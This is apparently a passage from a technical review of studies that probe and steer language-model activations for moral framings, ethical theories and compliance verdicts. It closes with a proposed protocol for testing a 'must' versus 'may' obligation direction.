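Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the two framings call for opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has one dose of a drug for two patients, a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old who joined the waiting list earlier. Giving it to the older patient counts as acceptable if the reason given is a first-come-first-served rule, and as unacceptable if the reason given is the extra years of life the child would gain.

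Before steering, Qwen answered four of the ten rule-framed questions correctly and eight of the ten consequence-framed ones. With Dir-A at +60, it got seven of the rule-framed questions right. None of its answers to the consequence-framed questions changed, although their margins moved by 2.61 on average. Shi argues that the steering must have corrected errors selectively, because a general bias towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups.

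That doesn't follow, because Shi attributes the unchanged answers to Qwen being too confident in them for the push to matter. A general bias would then produce the same pattern, changing the rule-framed answers Qwen was least sure of and leaving the confident answers alone. Comparing questions with equal starting margins would show which explanation is right. Also, only three answers changed, and if each were equally likely to become right or wrong, all three would become right one time in eight.

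In Shi's discussion of layers, a positive α pushes activations towards the consequence-framed side. If so, the rule-framed answers improved as the activations became less like those for rule-framed questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering made Qwen follow the rule more closely.

### New phrasings and a narrower claim

The strictest test of Dir-A used 32 hand-written questions (including the ten pairs) whose wording does not appear in the training data. Shi compared the activation classifier with three classifiers that use only the text.

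| Method for identifying the framing | Accuracy on familiar templates | Accuracy on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written list of keywords | 88% | 75% |
| Learned weights on single words | 100% | 50% |
| Learned weights on word pairs | 100% | 44% |
| Activations at layer 10 | 100% | 59% |

On the new phrasings, the activation classifier got 19 questions right and the single-word classifier got 16. (Shi reports an advantage of 15.6 points, but that is over the word-pair classifier, which did worse than the single-word classifier on this test.) Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. The keyword list got 24 right, probably because it is hard to ask about rules or outcomes without using a recognisable word.

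Shi also left out each of the four sources of scenarios in turn, training the classifier on the other three and testing it on the one left out. Accuracy was at least 90% for three sources but 52% for the fourth, where both framings open with the same words and differ only at the end. Dir-A did not predict whether Qwen would reason from rules or outcomes when a prompt suggested neither (correlation of −0.06).

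For these reasons, Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning in a question. On this account, a model whose activations separate the two framings has "distinguished two ways of being asked". An internalised norm should also show up when the wording is unfamiliar and when the prompt mentions no rule.

A direction built from "must" and "may" needs the same kind of test. Texts often state rules with "must", so the direction could partly measure whether a text discusses a rule. Scores for the four museum sentences should differ widely between the rows and hardly at all between the columns.

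### Probes for five ethical theories

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) compared whole theories instead of framings in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They used ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements that was also one of Shi's sources. It has separate sections for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (welfare), virtue (character), justice (fairness) and commonsense morality. For each section, they trained a linear probe to predict the correct judgement from a model's activations, then tested it on the other four sections. They did this in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

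Probes trained on one moral theory transfer unevenly to cases from another. In Llama-3.3-70B, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the deontology probe scored 67% on virtue cases, while the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice cases, no better than guessing. If the model represented only how acceptable an act is, every probe should work about equally well on every theory's cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that the theories occupy different but overlapping parts of activation space. The probes that failed still made highly confident predictions, so high confidence doesn't show that a probe suits the text.

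They also looked for cases where the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed. If the probes give probabilities p and q for the same answer, and each probe's confidence is twice its distance from 0.5, the conflict score is

C = |p − q| × (the lower of the two confidences)

For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. When Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, Mistral-7B's answers varied more on high-conflict cases (a correlation of 0.36), and two other models showed similar correlations. Hard questions could produce both the conflict and the variation, and the researchers did not control for difficulty.

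Their later checks weakened the main result considerably. When they rephrased the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probe directions changed how often a model chose option A over option B but did not make its moral judgements more accurate. The different formats of the benchmark's sections may therefore explain much of the uneven transfer between theories.

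The deontology probe separates correct from incorrect judgements within a set of cases about duty. Like the other probes, it does not measure whether a reason is duty-based. But some of its cases come unusually close to a contrast in normative force. In one that Shi reproduces, somebody who was supposed to bathe a dog replies that the dog is going to the groomer today. The judgement depends on whether the excuse lifts the duty, which is the difference between O p and ¬O p. Pairs of good and bad excuses could therefore help test a direction for obligation, as long as the phrasing varies enough.

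### Different directions with the same effect

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) examines six moral systems in 13 language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It finds that the moral information the models use lies in a shared endorsement subspace, a small set of dimensions that represent approval. Each system has its own direction within the subspace, but when researchers intervene, one system's direction can partly substitute for another's, and how well it does so depends on which system it replaces.

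Two directions can be distinct yet have the same effect on a model's verdict. Suppose, as a toy example, that the first entry of a vector represents endorsement and the second represents the choice of theory, and that the deontology vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian one is (4, −1). Their cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88. A probe that reads the second entry can always tell them apart, but if the model's verdict depends only on the first entry, adding either vector has the same effect on it.

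Real vectors can be just as similar. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) made one vector for Kant's ethics, the best-known duty-based theory, and one for utilitarianism. They computed each vector by subtracting a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian. In three models, the part that distinguished the two vectors made up only 5% to 8% of their squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.90 to 0.84.

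They then steered the models on eight new dilemmas, and another model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how much it applied each theory. Instructions to apply one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, changing the difference between them by 0.75 to 1 point. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed both scores in nearly the same way, and some matched pairs of vectors produced word-for-word identical responses. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so its failure to separate the ethical theories wasn't simply a general failure of steering.

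Subtracting the utilitarian vector from the Kantian one removes what they share. Yuan and colleagues also steer with difference directions like this. At its natural length, such a direction had only about a tenth of the effect of instructions, which was about the same as a random direction. Scaling it up raised the effect to 25% to 40% of that of instructions before the responses deteriorated too far. Subtracting "may" from "must" also removes shared content, and the resulting direction could be just as weak.

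The studies interpret the shared part differently. Xu and Sun found that it resembled the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical theory, so they interpret it as a request to apply some theory. The 13-model study describes it as endorsement. This difference may come from how the researchers built the vectors. The degree of overlap also varies. For six moral foundations, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports average cosines of only 0.23 to 0.27.

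Xu and colleagues and the 13-model study both find that models represent ethical theories as partly overlapping, but don't reduce them to one scale from good to bad. They agree less on causes, since steering along the first study's probe directions didn't improve moral judgements. The two findings may not be independent, because Xu and Sun cite an ICML workshop paper by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan about a shared endorsement subspace, which is probably the 13-model study under another title.

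Endorsement would be a poor substitute for normative force, because "Visitors must sign in" and "Visitors may sign in" both treat signing in as acceptable, but only the first requires it.

### Before and after instruction tuning

The 13-model study also found the endorsement subspace in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses, then reshaped the subspace. Later training on people's preferences between responses contributed less to the change.

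In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a short paper submitted to an ICML workshop on the inner workings of neural networks, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared a base model with its tuned version. They collected 100 dilemmas from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic and a condemning version of each. The versions differ in tone, rather than in whether they appeal to rules or consequences. After each version, they asked whether the actions were justified and subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes".

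| Measurement | Gemma-3-4B, base | Gemma-3-4B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy at detecting the tone from activations | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the yes–no score from condemning to sympathetic | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between the tone direction and the yes–no direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Both models' activations encode the tone, but only the tuned model's answers depend on it. The last row suggests that this is because, in the tuned model, the direction for tone partly aligns with the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the output. In the base model, the two directions are almost at right angles, so a change of tone barely affects the answer.

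Konrad and colleagues then identified ten attention heads in the tuned model that seemed to link tone to the answer. When they replaced the output of these heads with its average over the data set, the change in score fell from 12.18 to 5.04, compared with about 12.4 when they did the same to ten random heads. Nine other tuned models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, also gave higher yes–no scores to the sympathetic versions.

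Some of that sensitivity may be reasonable. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. In the sympathetic version he acts without hesitation, while in the condemning one he doesn't understand what is being asked of him. The versions differ in facts as well as tone, so a careful reader might judge them differently. The difference is also easy to detect, with accuracy of at least 85% at every layer of both models, but ordinary differences in vocabulary could account for much of that accuracy.

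Another possible explanation for the base model's flat result is that it didn't process the text as a question, since base models aren't trained to answer questions. A researcher comparing "must" and "may" in base and tuned models would need to check that the base model can answer simple yes–no questions in the same format. Without that check, a failure to steer its answers about what is compulsory would be weak evidence about whether it represents obligation.

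## Testing whether steering changes normative content or only the answer

Companies already use language models to decide whether a case complies with a regulation. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these verdicts depend on the regulation, then tried to improve them by steering. The steering did not help, and several likely reasons for this would also apply to a direction built from "must" and "may".

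### Steering towards "compliant"

Each prompt contained the first 300 characters of a rule, a description of a case, and a question about whether the case complied with the rule. The model had to answer "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". The cases covered 20 areas, from European data protection law to the policies of Reddit and GitHub. Four general-purpose models judged between 90% and 92% of the cases correctly. A fifth model, a safety classifier adapted to the task, did barely better than chance.

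The general-purpose models mostly didn't need the rule to answer correctly. When the researchers deleted it, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90.9% to 87.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Replacing "must" and "shall" with "must not" and "shall not" reverses the rule's meaning, but it changed only 7% of verdicts across the five models. The models could probably infer many of the answers from the case descriptions. Cutting the rules to 300 characters may also have removed the decisive clause from some of them.

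Sadhu and colleagues built a direction for each model and area by subtracting the average last-token activation for non-compliant cases from the average for compliant ones and scaling the result to length one. They chose the layer where this direction best separated held-out cases. They then added the direction at that layer, with strengths of ±0.5 and ±1, while the two Llama models answered.

They reported two groups of cases separately. In the stable cases, Llama-3.3-70B had given the same verdict after every change to the rule. In the sensitive cases, it had reversed its verdict after at least two of the three changes: deleting the rule, negating it, and replacing it with a rule from another area. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

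| Model and cases | α = −1 | α = −0.5 | No steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stable | 92.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sensitive | 79.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, stable | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, sensitive | 73.3 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 78.7 |

No steering strength gave significantly higher accuracy than the unsteered model. In the smaller model, every strength slightly lowered accuracy on the stable cases. In the larger one, steering towards "compliant" made almost no difference, while steering away from it lowered accuracy on the sensitive cases by 5.9 points. The losses could be due to chance. The table makes 16 comparisons with the unsteered models, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.003, and the smallest was 0.0044.

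Accuracy is an awkward measure of this kind of steering because half the sampled cases in most areas were compliant. A direction that fully controlled the verdict would make the model answer "Compliant" every time, and accuracy would drop to about 50%. Steering toward "Compliant" would raise accuracy only if it mainly changed verdicts that were wrongly "Non-compliant". The share of "Compliant" answers at each steering strength would have been more informative. Since accuracy barely moved, steering probably changed few verdicts of either kind.

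The steering may also have been too weak. The cases' projections onto the direction averaged 4.56 in absolute value for the smaller model and 3.31 for the larger one, so α = 1 shifted them by about 22% and 30% of those averages. The distance between the compliant and non-compliant averages would be a better measure for comparison, but the paper doesn't give it. The paper also doesn't report steering with random directions, so steering of that size in any direction might have caused the loss of 5.9 points.

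For each general-purpose model, Sadhu and colleagues found between 94 and 187 cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Replacing the rule in those cases changed the verdict 73% to 78% of the time. These cases are the ones to use for testing steering, because if a model would give the same verdict without any rule, a failure to steer it is weak evidence about how it represents rules.

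### The same direction with different answer letters

Steering can also appear to succeed when it has only changed which letter the model prefers. Gao, Peng and colleagues found this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), using NormBank, a collection of social norms that labels acts as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built directions from such pairs in four chatbot models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every prompt listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C, and they read the activation just before the answer.

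Steering along a direction from taboo to expected might raise the score of C because C stands for "expected" or because the direction is tied to the letter itself. To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the direction, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters. If A then stands for "expected", a direction that changes the judgement should raise the score of A, while one tied to the letter should still raise the score of C.

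The table gives the average change in the log odds of the target answer over the competing answer, minus the effect of random directions of equal length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
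| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every assignment except the original, the original letter gained more than the intended meaning, and under two of those the model moved away from the intended meaning. Testing only the original letters would have hidden this and made the result look excellent, since a shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100. The 2.18 is weaker evidence of a change in meaning than it looks, because taboo keeps the letter A in that row. Lowering A's score would count as moving away from taboo even if the direction affected only letters.

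Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. A label's place in its series (C, Z or 3) mattered more than its row on the page in all four models, and more than meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Qwen followed meaning more closely. The effect was much weaker with the new labels. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers, so much of what the direction captured was specific to the letters in the original prompts.

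A small part of each direction produced almost all of the letter effect. The researchers identified the dimensions in which a small change most affects the scores of A, B and C. The component of the steering direction in those dimensions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest produced 1.0%, and steering with it alone did not produce a stronger effect on meaning.

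Reading the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, removed 98% of the letter effect, but the resulting direction hardly changed the answers. Building a direction under each of the six letter assignments and averaging them worked better. This reduced letter-following in every model, and in Llama and Gemma the answers switched to following the meaning of the options. The test used the same six assignments as the construction, so it doesn't show how well the averaged direction would work in an unfamiliar format.

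Replacing letters with words does not fully solve the problem. Gao and colleagues built another direction from prompts that contained only a label, such as "taboo" or "expected". When the model had to answer in those words, this direction shifted the log odds by 2.62, close to the 2.85 from the direction built from scenarios. In a study of "must" and "may", steering could likewise make the model more likely to say "compulsory" without changing how it interprets the rule.

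The result was more favourable with invented words. The prompt defined "dax" as taboo, "blicket" as normal and "wug" as expected, and steering moved the answer in the intended direction in all twelve combinations of model and contrast. This suggests that steering has some effect on meaning, although the definitions were still in the original order, which could have helped.

Even if steering changes meaning, it may not improve a model's judgement. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped the models tell apart the two contexts in a pair, such as the chef's and the engineer's, and found that if anything it made them slightly worse. The same vector goes into both prompts, so it has no built-in way to favour "expected" for the chef alone. For the same reason, adding a "compliant" direction to every case was unlikely to correct the mistakes in Sadhu and colleagues' experiment.

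On a test of logical relations between sentences, steering followed the answer letter more than the meaning in three of the four models, again with Qwen as the exception. But on a third data set, about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the average effect followed meaning however the letters were assigned. That experiment used a different steering strength and, in three of the models, earlier layers, so the subject may not explain the different result.

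### Multiple choice and free text

Balancing the answer letters in the prompts used to build a direction does not guarantee that a result carries over to ordinary text. Gao and colleagues also tested Panickssery and colleagues' published directions for refusal, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two Llama 2 models. The refusal and hallucination directions kept nearly their full effect when Gao and colleagues swapped the answer letters, presumably because Panickssery and colleagues had built them from prompts in which either letter could match the behaviour.

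In free text, however, the refusal direction did not increase refusals. Its average effect was −0.13 on a ten-point scale, within the range of chance, even though the steering was twice as strong as in the multiple-choice test. By contrast, the sycophancy direction did not increase sycophancy in multiple choice but raised it by 1.11 points in free text. Three language models scored the 918 responses, and their scores agreed closely with those of people who rated 180 of the responses without knowing which had been steered.

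A model steered from "may" toward "must" might choose "compulsory" from a list and still write a story in which visitors walk past the desk without consequences. A researcher who tested only free text could miss the effect on the model's choice from the list.

### What makes a direction reliable

Steering can shift answers in the desired direction on average and still fail on many individual questions. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

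Behaviours steered better when the pair differences agreed and the two groups separated cleanly, the two predictors mentioned earlier. A simple sign of poor agreement is that the average difference m is much shorter than the individual differences dᵢ, because they partly cancel. If every difference has length L, and the average cosine similarity between any two is c, then with many pairs

‖m‖ ≈ L√c

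The individual differences were about twice as long as m for the behaviours that steered best (c ≈ 0.25), and more than four times as long for those that steered worst (c below about 0.06). A researcher can calculate this ratio before steering.

Close agreement among the activation differences from pairs of "must" and "may" sentences would be weak evidence of reliable steering. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Those instructions made the differences agree much more closely, but the directions steered no more reliably. One likely reason is that the instructions gave every pair the same contrast in wording, which dominated the differences. Pairs of "must" and "may" sentences also share a contrast in wording, by design.

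Behaviours that steered poorly with one type of prompt generally steered poorly with the others too, even though directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 across prompt types. Braun concludes that no single direction represents these behaviours well. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions given to one model released in 2023.

### A direction that could be read but did not control choices

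A direction can separate two kinds of prompt well without giving any control over the model's behaviour, as *Representation Without Control* found with Gemma 3 4B. The study compares "realised" gains and losses, which are settled, with those still only on paper. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a realised one. The researchers built a direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts about the two kinds of outcome. The realised prompt had the larger projection 91% of the time on new pairs from the same source, and 81% of the time on prompts that asked the model to choose a bet or an investment.

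They then steered the model while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change in both was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards realised outcomes, and by 12 francs when they steered towards paper outcomes. If the direction controlled risk-taking, the wager should have risen in one case and fallen in the other.

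Steering had a little more effect when the model only had to name the type of outcome. The share of "realised" answers rose from 14.0% to 19.8% with positive steering and fell to 12.0% with negative steering. The check was rough because it used a slightly different direction and some prompts repeated their instructions. Still, it suggests that asking a steered model whether a rule is compulsory is an easier test than asking what follows from the rule.

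A weakness of the experiment is that the unsteered choices gave no clear sign that the model used the distinction. Across 25 models, including many besides Gemma, responses depended on the framing but did not follow the human pattern. In Gemma, each standard deviation increase in a prompt's projection went with a wager 84 francs larger, but only 5 francs larger after controlling for the prompt's content. The direction may have accurately measured something that the model did not use to choose a wager. Obligation offers a better test, because a model that understands the rule should give opposite answers about a visitor who doesn't sign in, depending on whether the rule uses "must" or "may".

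### A protocol for "must" and "may"

The protocol below combines these experiments with the controls on wording described earlier. It is not a published procedure, and no one appears to have run it on a direction from "may" to "must". Each step addresses a particular way steering could fail or mislead.

1. Check the unsteered model first. Keep only questions whose answers change when "must" replaces "may" in the prompt, and set aside those it answers the same way with no rule at all. Otherwise a failure to steer may only mean that the model was not using the rule, as in most of Sadhu and colleagues' cases.

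2. Divide the pairs by topic into three sets, for building the direction, choosing the layer and strength, and measuring the effect. This keeps a lucky choice of settings from passing for a real effect.

3. Put random directions of equal length through the same steps. They show how far an arbitrary push moves the answers. Ordinary random directions may be too easy to beat, because little of their length falls in the dimensions that affect the answer. Gao and colleagues therefore also drew random directions within those dimensions. These changed the overall spread of answers almost as much as the real component did, but with hardly any preference for the original letters.

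4. Use both signs and several strengths. A negative push should make "Visitors must sign in" less binding, and if both signs have the same effect, the direction is probably disturbing the model in some general way. Several strengths are necessary because the effect need not keep growing. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, with the peak at a different strength for each prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported their predictions. A single strength could therefore miss an effect, or catch it only after it has faded.

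5. Ask for the answer in several formats. Swap the letters, reverse the order of the options, and use full words and invented codewords, after checking that the unsteered model can use the codewords. An effect that follows the original letter or word across these formats is an effect on the output.

6. Score free text for the duties it implies. A count of "must" would miss duties stated in other words. The scorer should see the original rule and not know whether steering was on. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries in thirteen models and found that strong steering led to invented facts that suited the steered property. A steered summary of museum rules might similarly add a penalty that the museum never mentioned, so the scorer should record additions separately from changes to the stated rule.

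7. Steer epistemic and neutral texts. "She may be an expert" contains no permission, so making it sound more certain would point to a general effect of strength or to the word itself. A sentence about the weather should not acquire an obligation. These texts should be steered as strongly as the rules, a match that Liga and Yu's neutral prompts lacked.

8. Measure fluency and general ability at every strength. A damaged model may answer "yes" for reasons unrelated to obligation. In the summaries, strengths above 2 brought repetition and lower quality, although the figure does not carry over to directions scaled to length one. Simple arithmetic and reading questions would show whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

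For every step, the researcher should report both the average and the share of items that moved the wrong way. An ordinary instruction, such as telling the model to treat sign-in as compulsory, also gives a useful comparison. In the summarisation experiments, instructions did little harm to quality and worked about as well as steering in larger models.

### Has the visitor broken a rule?

Suppose the prompt is "Visitors may sign in. A visitor walks past the desk without signing in. Has she broken a rule?" The unsteered model should answer "no", and with "must" in the first sentence it should answer "yes". Say the log odds of "yes" against "no" are −4 with "may" and +5 with "must". (All numbers here are invented.) If steering raises the log odds for the "may" prompt to −1, the model still answers "no", but the log odds have moved a third of the way to the "must" value. If random directions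 of equal length move them by 0.3 on average, the result is worth investigating further.

Steering might change the answer to this question for different reasons. It might have turned the permission into a duty, made the word "yes" more likely, or made the model more likely to find fault. Two further questions distinguish these explanations. The table shows the answers we would expect under each one if steering were strong enough to change them.

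| Question after "Visitors may sign in" | Without steering | Permission has become a duty | "Yes" is more likely | Fault-finding is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor doesn't sign in. Has she broken a rule? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor doesn't sign in. Has she followed the rules? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A visitor signs in. Has she broken a rule? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The researcher would then repeat the first question with answer letters. Let s₁ be the shift towards "has broken a rule" when A stands for that answer, and s₂ the shift towards it when B does. If the effects of meaning and letter simply add up, then

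effect of meaning = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

effect of letter = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

If s₁ = 3 and s₂ = −1, the effect of meaning is 1 and the effect of the letter is 2. Someone who tested only the first arrangement would have attributed the whole shift of 3 to obligation.

A free-text test could have the model continue a story from the moment the visitor passes the desk. If the receptionist calls her back because nobody gets in without signing, the text implies a duty even without the word "must". A continuation in which the receptionist thinks the visitor must be in a hurry contains the word but implies no duty.

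A direction that passes these tests could still represent pressure to sign in instead of normative force. Steering "Visitors must not sign in" with a negative α would help distinguish the two. If the direction represents normative force, the prohibition should weaken, and a visitor who signs in should no longer count as breaking a rule. If it represents pressure to sign in, the steering should discourage signing in even more, and the visitor should still count as breaking a rule.

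Steering might also work by making the model treat the word "may" as if it were "must". All the answers about the visitor would then change to fit an obligation, because the model would be reasoning from a different sentence. To test for this, the researcher could steer the model on a permission that contains neither word, such as "Reception keeps a book for anyone who likes signing it", and ask again whether a visitor who walks past the book without signing has broken a rule.
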